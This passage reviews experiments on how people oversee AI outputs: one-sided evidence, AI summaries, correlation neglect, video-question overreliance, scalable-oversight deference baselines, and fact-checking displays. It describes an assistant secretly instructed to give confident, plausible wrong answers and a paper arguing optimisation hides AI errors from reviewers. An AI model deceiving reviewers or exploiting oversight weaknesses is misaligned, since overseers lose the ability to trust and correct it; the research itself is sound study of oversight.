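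Closing the gap did not necessarily make the estimates accurate. In one of the two cases, students who answered the question estimated 8.6 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's side and 6.8 after reading the defendant's. Jurors in the earlier experiments, who had read or heard both sides, had estimated a little over 10.

After making their estimates, the same students said whether seeing both sides would have made them more confident. Sixty percent expected to be more confident and 25% less, although in the earlier experiments people who saw both sides were less confident than those who saw one. A reviewer's answer to the abstract question "would it help to see the rest?" may therefore be a poor guide to how certain that reviewer feels about a particular case.

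The bias was greatest when both sides had strong arguments and the jurors were evenly split, and small when the jurors were nearly unanimous. A one-sided summary will therefore often lead to the same decision as the full file in a clear case, but it misleads people most in a close case, where the omitted side could change the decision.

People sometimes hold weak evidence against the person who presents it. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found in four experiments that hearing a weak case for one side often made people more confident that the other side was correct. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with only circumstantial evidence. Jurors may then think the defendant less likely to be guilty than before, perhaps because they assume that a prosecutor with stronger evidence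 would have used it.

This finding doesn't contradict Brenner and colleagues, who found the strongest bias when both sides were persuasive. But it suggests that people can reason about missing evidence when they know a speaker is trying to win and the speaker's best effort is poor. A fluent AI summary gives readers neither cue.

### An AI summary before or after the reviews

Readers may assume an AI summary is neutral, and they can often look at some of the material behind it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how much it matters which one people see first. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. Participants rated how they felt about each product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales. They did this three times: after reading the product description,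 after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and after reading the other. Each participant was randomly assigned to see either the summary first or the reviews first for all four products.

The positive set of Amazon reviews had two five-star and two four-star reviews, and the negative set had two one-star and two two-star reviews. Participants didn't see the star ratings. For the summaries, the researchers hand-edited the AI-generated paragraphs on Amazon's product pages into positive and negative versions that covered the same features. For example, the camera's autofocus is fast in the positive version and slow in the negative one. Each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews across the four products.

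In the study's statistical model, a summary shifted people's feelings about a product in the summary's direction by an estimated 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. Reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. When shown first, a negative summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3. This may be partly because the product descriptions had already given people a good impression, leaving little room for a positive summary to improve it.

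Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance". However, a person can find a source unhelpful and still know that it changed their mind.

An optional question after each product came closest to measuring perceived adequacy: "Did you feel you had all the information necessary to make the decision?" The researchers sorted the written answers into yes and no. Participants said they had enough information in 89.3% of cases when the summary and reviews agreed, and in 80.6% when they conflicted about whether the product was good. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who answer an optional question may differ from those who skip it.

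The direction of the difference matters more than its size, because people felt better informed when they had the less representative picture. Amazon had both favourable and unfavourable reviews of every product. Participants whose sources agreed had seen only one end of that range, while those whose sources conflicted had some indication that opinions varied. Some participants noticed the problem and asked for negative reviews after reading positive ones, or the reverse. Others asked for the distribution of star ratings, which would have shown that their four reviews came from one end of it.

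Nobody in this experiment read all of a product's reviews, so the experiment can't show how accurately participants judged whether they had enough information. The school experiment included a group with full information but did not involve AI. Neither experiment shows what happens when an AI system selects the evidence.

### Agreement between sources that share their evidence

Wang and colleagues made the summaries conflict with the reviews by editing the summaries. Amazon normally generates its summaries from customer reviews, so a summary will tend to agree with the reviews below it. This agreement is some evidence that the summary is accurate, but much weaker evidence that the product is good, because the summary and the reviews are both based on what the same customers wrote.

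Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how this mistake affects people who receive AI recommendations. The paper cites experiments by the economists Enke and Zimmermann as evidence that people make the mistake, but is itself purely theoretical.

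One of their medical examples shows how much it matters whether two opinions are independent. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%. But if the AI relies on exactly the same signs in the same X-ray as the doctor, it flags the same patients, so its flag adds nothing. The probability is then still 6.5%, but a doctor who mistakes the AI's flag for an independent opinion will think it is 83.1%.

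The general model covers partial overlap as well. A reviewer wants to estimate some quantity, such as the quality of a product. The reviewer starts with general background knowledge, has some evidence about the case, and receives the AI's estimate. Each of these has a precision, which is one divided by its variance, so a more precise source has smaller errors. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of the background knowledge, *τ*_H that of the human's evidence and *τ*_A that of the AI's estimate, and let *T* be their sum. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the reviewer already has. If the reviewer ignores the overlap, the average squared error is

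1/*T* + 2*λτ*_A/*T*²

The first term is the error that the reviewer would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap. Suppose that all three precisions are 1. A reviewer working without the AI has an average squared error of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. With the AI's estimate and complete overlap, the error is

1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 ≈ 0.56

The reviewer believes it is 1/3. The AI's estimate has made the reviewer's judgment slightly worse while making it seem a third better.

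To see why, suppose a reviewer knows that products score 0 on average and has equally precise evidence pointing to a score of 6. The best estimate is halfway, at 3. The AI, working from the same evidence, also reports 6. A reviewer who counts the AI's report as new evidence averages 0, 6 and 6, and gets 4 instead of 3.

The table applies the same formula to smaller overlaps. Its last column gives the error of an ideal reviewer who counts the shared evidence only once.

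| Overlap | Error the reviewer expects | Actual error | Error if shared evidence counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Double-counting increases the estimate's error only modestly, by at most 0.06 in this example, but it distorts the reviewer's confidence in the estimate far more. At 75% overlap, the reviewer is no more accurate than they would have been without the AI but expects the error to be a third smaller, so they are likely to stop looking for evidence too soon.

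Amin and colleagues show that when the overlap is below one half, the AI's estimate always improves the reviewer's accuracy, even if the reviewer ignores the overlap. Above one half, it helps only if the AI's precision, *τ*_A, exceeds (*τ*₀ + *τ*_H)(2*λ* − 1). They suggest interfaces that separate what the AI adds from what the reviewer already knows. The size of the effect in real reviewers is still unknown, because they assume that people ignore overlap completely but otherwise know exactly how reliable each source is.

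Overlap also depends on how much the AI has read that the person checking it hasn't. If an AI summarises 4,000 reviews and a shopper reads four of them at random, the shopper has seen 0.1% of the AI's evidence, and agreement is some evidence that the summary is accurate. The model treats every piece of evidence as an unbiased sample, so it does not cover the case in which the AI also picks the four reviews. An AI that picks four reviews to match its summary can produce agreement almost regardless of what the other 3,996 customers wrote.

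## People who skip the source and people who research the answer

In the product experiment, the researchers put the customer reviews on the shoppers' screens. Reviewers at work often have to decide for themselves whether to take the time to open the source. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, measured how often people do so. They gave participants videos, questions about the videos and an AI assistant that could answer the questions, and logged which parts of each video people played.

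### Answers without the video

The researchers recruited people in the US and UK through Prolific and analysed 8,253 answers from 917 of them. The experiment had three rounds, which were about the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the Olympic Games and the 2023 loss of the Titan submersible. In each round, participants had three videos and three factual questions, such as what the thieves dropped. They typed each answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. About half the participants had videos of less than a minute, and the rest had videos of one to five minutes.

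Møller and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. A control group had only the videos. A second group could also question an assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model, that had processed the videos. A third group had the same assistant, but for the last round the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible wrong answers. This group's assistant was right 90% to 97% of the time in the first two rounds and about 9% of the time in the last. The researchers also told it to sound certain and to refer to real moments in the videos, so its wrong answers looked much like its right ones.

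People with an assistant looked at the source much less than those without one. They watched the relevant part of the video before about 45% of their answers, compared with 75% in the control group. For 42% of answers, they relied on the assistant alone.

While the assistant was reliable, skipping the video lowered people's accuracy only slightly. With long videos, they got 93% of answers right when they had watched the relevant part and 85% when they had not. But when the assistant began giving wrong answers, people who had not watched got only about 20% right. This group gave 45% of the answers about short videos in that round and 60% of those about long ones. People who had watched got about 81% right for long videos, 5 points below watchers in the control group. For short videos, they were 9 points below.

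Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5. People were slightly less confident when they had not watched the video, but the switch to wrong answers made almost no difference. People who skipped the long videos were about as confident when they were right 20% of the time as when they were right 85%. A five-point rating can't be converted into a calibration gap, but a supervisor relying on these ratings would have had no warning that the assistant had failed.

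Participants chose whether to watch, so some of the difference between watchers and non-watchers may come from the kind of person who watches. In the control group, people who had not watched still got about half the answers right for long videos. Some answers were general knowledge, such as that the Louvre used to be a palace. A segment also counted as watched only if someone had played more than half of it, so non-watchers could have seen part of it.

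Comparing whole groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. By a rough calculation from the figures above, overall accuracy for long videos was about 75% in the control group and a little under 45% in the group whose assistant gave wrong answers. Access to that assistant lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average, even though everyone had the videos and could have ignored it.

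### Why people did not look

The simplest explanation for skipping the source is that checking it takes time. By the third round, people with the reliable assistant finished 15% faster than the control group when the videos were short and 37% faster when they were long. Møller and colleagues paid participants for their time and mention no bonus for right answers, so participants had little reason to check.

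Participants relied on the assistant alone more often when the videos were long, which fits this explanation. But details are also harder to find in longer videos, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the time needed from the effect of the task's difficulty. Neither seems to be the whole explanation, because even with videos under a minute long, people in the third group relied on the assistant alone for 40% of their answers in the last round.

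Experience with the assistant probably mattered too. Among people whose assistant stayed reliable, the share of answers that relied on it alone rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third for long videos, and from 22% to 42% for short ones. People more likely learned that the assistant was quick and usually right than simply got tired of watching. Fatigue should have made the control group watch much less as well, but the rate at which they watched fell by only 3 points for long videos and 1 point for short ones. Given what people had seen, trusting the assistant in the third round was reasonable, even for those whose assistant the researchers had changed.

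Some people became suspicious when the assistant began giving wrong answers. The share of answers that relied on it alone fell by 2 or 3 percentage points, while in the group with the reliable assistant it rose by 5 points for short videos and 9 for long ones. People whose assistant gave wrong answers were also more likely to watch the relevant segment after asking it. They did so before 16% of answers about short videos and 14% about long ones, compared with 8% and 10% in the group with the reliable assistant. This checking took time, and with short videos the assistant no longer made them faster than the control group.

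The 20% figure shows that people who skip the source are only about as accurate as the assistant, and that they may not notice when its accuracy changes. It is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary use, because it comes from an assistant that was wrong nine times out of ten.

### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Looking at the evidence may not be enough if the person can't tell what it means. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had much less chance of recognising the right answer. Their study is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It uses a demanding baseline called deference, accepting every answer the AI gives. If people who check the AI's answers are less accurate than this baseline, their checking has made the results worse.

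In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave the probability that each answer was right before and after discussing the question with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

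Participants could not use the internet, but they received advice on how to question the AI. For example, they could ask about specific facts, or reset the conversation and ask again to see whether the AI contradicted itself. Half of them first read two arguments by the AI, one for each possible answer.

Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the AI and 71% of the time afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the AI's original answers. Those who had not read the two arguments scored 69%, significantly below the AI. Those who had read them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the AI's score, and their improvement was not significantly different from the other group's.

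Reading both arguments did seem to help when the AI was wrong. People who had read them moved less towards the AI's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this second comparison. However, the probabilities these participants gave were less accurate overall. The AI was usually right, so people who moved less towards its answers were often being too cautious.

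### When deferring beats checking

Checking lost participants more right answers than it gained them. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had originally answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. For overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have got about 82% of the other questions right, so they rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, checking added about 9 percentage points to overall accuracy and took away about 13.

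Let *q* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The reviewer's accuracy is

*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*c*

Deference gives an accuracy of *q*, so checking is better only when

*c*/*r* > *q*/(1 − *q*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. At 75% accuracy these are 3 to 1, so for checking to beat deferring to the AI, a reviewer must be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. The participants were only about twice as likely (37.5% against 18%). At those rates, checking would have beaten deference if the AI had been right less than about 68% of the time.

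The table shows how this works for an invented reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The last column gives the largest share of right answers the reviewer could reject and still do as well as someone who accepts every answer.

| AI's accuracy, and accuracy with deference | Accuracy with checking | Highest share of right answers the reviewer can reject |
|---|---|---|
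| 60% | 70% | 27% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 0.4% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. Checking stops being useful because errors become rare, as with the earlier reviewer of 100 outputs.

This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is fair for a quiz but often not for oversight. Out of 1,000 outputs from an AI that is right 99% of the time, the hypothetical reviewer would catch 4 of the 10 errors and wrongly reject 99 good outputs. That is worthwhile if accepting an error does more than about 25 times as much harm as rejecting a good output. This could be true when the error is a dangerous prescription and a rejection only means that a pharmacist checks the prescription again.

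The table is also based on the assumption that a better AI's errors are as easy to catch as a worse one's. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising AI agents that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the invented reviewer caught only 10% of errors from an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy with checking would be 82% instead of 85%. The paper's argument is about the likely effect of training and doesn't include a measured catch rate.

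Recchia's participants may have caught fewer than 37.5% of the AI's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation, though it had answered wrongly when the researchers first tested it. In another 12, the participant had, for example, entered the wrong choice by mistake or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, people drew contradictory statements from the AI, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both. These 40 cases make up 21% of the questions the AI originally got wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against an AI that was consistently wrong.

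People can be right more often than if they always accepted the AI's answer, even without evaluating its reasoning. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model did better than the model alone or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that, on factual questions, many participants may have relied on their own knowledge where they had it and accepted the model's answer otherwise.

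Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives 70% accuracy. An AI is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses their own answers where they know them and the AI's answers elsewhere, they will be right 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85% of the time. But if the AI is right 75% of the time and its correct answers include every question the person knows, the same strategy gives only 75%, which is no better than using the AI alone.

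The evidence for this explanation is that people sent fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). However, people may also send more messages when a question is hard, which would produce the same pattern.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Participants in the first experiment had about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. In the second, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more opportunity to check the answers. They recruited 106 people in the UK from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and gave each person 48 questions over several weeks, on topics similar to those in the first experiment. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and revised their probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without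 AI, before giving a final probability. As in the first experiment, GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions made no significant difference: people were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without. After about 16 hours of research each, neither group had done better than someone would have done by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

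Scores varied little from person to person, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points excluding the research questions. If each person had independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller variation suggests that people tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if they were mostly following the AI.

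Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without seeing any AI answers. These ten averaged 73%, with scores ranging from 50% to 90%, and the best two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. With so few people, the true average could easily be nine points higher or lower. The researchers also did not assign people to this group at random, so comparing the groups can't show whether seeing the AI's answers helped or harmed the average person.

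### Confidence in wrong answers

People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so what they found did have some effect.

The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) quotes participants who had become more confident in a wrong answer. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. Another had not understood the legal question and went with the AI because it was usually right. Recchia and colleagues favour confirmation bias as the explanation, meaning the tendency to look for and give weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. This fits the first participant, who took a lack of contradiction as support, but not the second, who deferred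 to the AI.

A person who searches, finds nothing wrong and becomes more confident isn't necessarily biased. Suppose that 75 of an AI's 100 answers are right, and that a search exposes 30% of the wrong ones without casting doubt on any right ones. The search exposes 7.5 wrong answers and leaves 92.5 answers, of which 75 are right. A sensible reviewer should then be about 81% confident in each remaining answer, up from 75%.

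But the reviewer's average confidence across all the wrong answers should still fall. In this example, the reviewer has rejected 30% of them and is 81% confident in the other 70%, so the average falls from 75% to 57%. In the experiment, the average rose, so unlucky searches by sensible reviewers are not enough to explain the result.

Confirmation bias is one possible explanation, but the evidence may also have been misleading. GPT-4 got 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and searches on those questions may tend to turn up pages that support the wrong answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show some people the AI's answer and have others research the same questions without it. If confidence in the wrong answers rose equally in both groups, seeing the AI's answer first would not be the cause. The ten people who worked without AI were too few to settle this.

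Lack of time or motivation seems less important here than in the video experiment. The first 67 participants earned a flat $17.50 per question. The other 39 also earned $15 for each right answer and could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, though few did. Confidence in wrong answers rose in this second group too. The difficulty of the questions is harder to rule out as a cause, since few participants had any training in law or medicine. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker when experts check the answers.

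### What to tell reviewers to check

Telling reviewers to check the source would address the main problem in the video experiment, which was that many people never watched the videos. The videos contained the answers, and anyone could understand them. Watching was associated with higher accuracy even when the assistant was reliable, so the main drawback of checking was the time it took. The instruction might help less than the results suggest, because people told to watch may pay less attention than those who chose to. Some participants also answered incorrectly after watching the relevant segment.

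A reviewer may not need to check every answer to discover that a system is usually wrong. In the round when the assistant was wrong nine times out of ten, someone who checked a single answer against the video would have had about a 90% chance of picking a wrong one. Spot checks are poor at catching occasional errors, however. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a single check has only a 5% chance of finding an error.

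In the second Recchia experiment, participants were told to check and spent 20 minutes doing so. The first 67 were also told to use any spare time to verify specific claims in the AI's answer. Checking claims this way can mislead reviewers because an argument for a wrong answer may consist mostly of true statements, and each one they confirm makes the argument look stronger.

In one of the Lojban questions, participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that were identical except that one used *klaku* for "cry" and the other used *krixa*. Looking up those two words could settle the question, since *krixa* means to cry out or howl. But one of GPT-4's suggested research questions was whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both translations began with those words, so even an accurate answer could not help anyone choose between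 them.

For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Among the first 67 participants, people who received GPT-4's research questions did slightly worse than people who did not (72% against 74%). This difference did not appear among later participants, so it may have been due to chance or to the change in pay and instructions.

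It might be better to tell reviewers to look for diagnostic evidence. For a two-choice question, that means researching the answer the AI rejected as well as the one it chose. The first experiment offers some support for this, since people who read arguments for both answers did better when the AI was wrong. Showing evidence beside the AI's verdict could save reviewers the search, but that evidence would also need to be diagnostic.

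Reviewers could also do their research before they see the AI's answer. Suppose a person working alone is right 73% of the time on two-choice questions, an AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on about 62% of questions, and their shared answer will be right 89% of the time. The other 38% can go to an expert. In the second experiment, people saw the AI's answer first, so their agreement with it was much weaker evidence that it was right. Researching first would help less if the pages a person finds online overlap with the text the AI learned from.

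## Fact-checkers and innovation screeners given reasons or evidence

The freelancers in the second Recchia experiment spent about 20 minutes per question searching for evidence. An interface can save reviewers that search by showing them the documents the AI used, along with its verdict, its certainty or its reasons. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these displays in a fact-checking task.

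### Documents one click away

The researchers recruited 208 English speakers through Prolific and showed each eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as one that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model, had judged each claim true or false using two short documents, and was right about four of the eight. Participants saw the model's verdict and a certainty score, and could click to read the documents on the same page. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

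Warren and colleagues showed people the AI's verdict and score and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and the third read only a sentence restating the verdict and score.

About 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they had based their decision on the evidence 68% of the time, compared with 52% for the explanation and 41% for the verdict. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. They suspect that participants looked at the evidence more often because it was in the same window, though they also note that people may take fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions.

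Participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They used wrong predictions 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the certainty and 36% with neither, but these differences were not statistically significant. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated with the signal detection formula given earlier, was about 1.0 in all three groups, so the explanations did not noticeably help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

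The explanations reduced how much people read. Among people given one, 55% to 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Reading less did no visible harm, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and had been edited for quality by the researchers.

People also used more of the predictions with high certainty scores (63%) than of those with low scores (47%). The score did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty predictions were wrong as often as low-certainty ones.

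The experiment can't show how the evidence affected reliance, because all three groups could open the documents. People without the documents might or might not have used wrong predictions more than 36% of the time. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI, which is plausible but untested. Caution was also easy, since people who chose "do more research" didn't have to do any.

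### Agreement of 50% and 64%

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints *Show me the evidence*, which Sun co-wrote, and adds an analysis in an appendix. People agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% of the time when they said they had not. This analysis uses the same data from the same 208 participants, so it is not independent support for the experiment.

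As in the parole experiment, the AI was right half the time, so these rates alone can't show whether people caught its errors or rejected its right answers. The table shows two extreme possibilities, both consistent with the published averages if people used the evidence equally often for right and wrong predictions. A good decision means using a right prediction or declining a wrong one.

| Where the evidence made a difference | Used the evidence? | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Agreement | Good decisions |
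|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the AI was wrong | Yes | 73% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Only when the AI was wrong | No | 73% | 55% | 64% | 59% |
| Only when the AI was right | Yes | 64% | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| Only when the AI was right | No | 92% | 36% | 64% | 78% |

The agreement rates are the same in both cases, but in the first, people who used the evidence made good decisions 14 percentage points more often than people who didn't, and in the second, 14 points less often.

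Even breaking the results down by whether the AI was right would not show that the evidence changed anyone's mind, because people chose whether to use it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Someone like this is likely to read the documents and to reject the prediction, whatever the documents contain. People who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more, with a correlation of −0.29. A verdict that looks odd could have the same effect, because it gives people a reason both to check it and to reject it.

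The comparison also depends on what people said after they decided. Most participants had opened both documents for every claim, so many decisions counted as made without evidence must have come from people who had seen it. Some may have named the evidence as a basis for their decision only when it gave them a clear reason to object. The same problem affects the finding that people were slightly more confident when they used the evidence (5.82 against 5.62 out of 7). Researchers have to randomly assign who sees the evidence to measure its effect.

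### One assistant, nine displays

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked participants to judge whether sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence. The researchers built an assistant that split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that reached the most common verdict.

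The assistant was right about 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average person working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues focused on these sentences because a well-designed system would send them to a person.

The study had ten groups of about 72 participants. One group worked without the assistant, and each of the others saw a different display of its output. The table gives accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The "about 45%" is calculated from the same group's other two figures and the assistant's accuracy.

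| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped people when the assistant was right and harmed them when it was wrong, so overall they did little better than people working alone. The search results and quotes, the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy, helped people when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

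People who saw the quotes misjudged 36% of the sentences that the assistant got wrong. People working alone misjudged 38.5% of the same sentences, so the assistant doesn't appear to have caused these errors.

Showing the assistant's confidence didn't prevent overreliance. On sentences the assistant got wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted people, by roughly nine percentage points, even though the score was low on all of these sentences. The researchers had also warned participants in several places that the output could be misleading.

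Jain and colleagues conclude that people overrely on a verdict when it comes with a confidence score or with evidence and reasoning, because the verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy when it was wrong. This conclusion is weaker than their other findings, since at least one of the displays that fell short of significance had an estimated effect almost as large as that of the verdict with confidence (−0.34 against −0.36 in the statistical model). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that showing only the verdict prevents overreliance.

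Another group saw two full arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. They were 64.9% accurate, not significantly different from people working alone, and the arguments didn't help when the assistant was right or hurt when it was wrong. Reading arguments for both answers had seemed to help Recchia's participants when the AI was wrong. The two-argument display had twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored it.

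### Why the quotes helped

For each sentence, Jain and colleagues took the quotes from one of the runs that had reached the assistant's verdict, so a wrong verdict could have come with quotes chosen to support it. The quotes did no measurable harm, which suggests that the assistant often found useful material and then misread it. The researchers acknowledge that they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right and did not check whether the quotes were right. An assistant that found only misleading pages could still mislead people, even without showing them a verdict.

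Hiding the AI's verdict isn't enough by itself to improve people's decisions. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, search results without the selected quotes made no significant difference to accuracy. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes an experiment in which people received evidence for and against the possible answers but no recommendation. They engaged little with the evidence and did not make significantly better decisions. The quotes in Jain and colleagues' experiment were short and linked to their sources, which may have made them easier to use. However, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which people also overrelied on a model's answers when the model had low confidence.

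Paying people for accuracy did not remove the overreliance. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences the assistant got wrong, people working alone were 67% accurate with the bonus and 61% accurate without it. But even with the bonus, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on these sentences than people working alone. This counts against Ziadeh and Knoche's suggestion that automation bias in crowd workers comes mainly from a lack of incentive to check. The advantage of seeing the quotes was smaller with the bonus (72.4% against 68.9% for people working alone) and no longer statistically significant.

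The advantage did not last into a later round with people from the same pool, who had become more practised. Accuracy without help on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate than having no help. Practice is a likely explanation, but the less capable participants may also have dropped out. The quotes may therefore be most useful to people who are still learning to check.

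Participants in every group rated their confidence on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues did not analyze these ratings. The experiment therefore shows which display helped people judge the sentences, but not whether people knew when they had seen enough evidence.

### When reasons would be worth showing

The figures in the table also suggest when it would be better to show the reasoning and verdicts. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the assistant is right. If people's accuracy on right and wrong cases stayed the same, their overall accuracy would be

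with the quotes: 0.793*q* + 0.64(1 − *q*)

with the reasoning and verdicts as well: 0.86*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*)

People do better with the quotes alone when *q* is below about 74%, and better with the full display when it is higher, because the assistant then misleads them less often. But once *q* is above about 76%, they would be more accurate if they accepted every verdict than if they used either display.

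On these figures, showing reasons would be best only if the assistant were right 74% to 76% of the time. These limits are rough, because people's accuracy would also change on easier sentences and the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays worked better than the quotes on sentences where the assistant was more confident. They also found that people who rated every sentence did no better than the assistant, whichever display they had. Displays that make people follow a good assistant more closely are useful mainly where people's own judgment adds little.

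### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

A fact-checker can look for a source that settles whether a sentence is true, but someone screening proposals for new ventures has to predict which ones have promise, and there may be no such source. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage proposals. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation without reasons (which the researchers call "black-box" advice), and some saw an AI recommendation with a written rationale.

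Some of the evaluators were experts. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, describes 72 experts and 156 community screeners working with MIT Solve, a programme that supports new solutions to social problems.

Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Written reasons made evaluators even more likely to follow the AI, particularly when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. This fits Brenner and colleagues' argument that consistent evidence makes people more confident. If a rationale gives a proposal low marks on every criterion for the same reason, it may look like several pieces of evidence when it is closer to one.

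Yet both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. This counts against the claim that reasons weaken oversight so much that people would decide better without AI. Here, more agreement with the AI went with better decisions.

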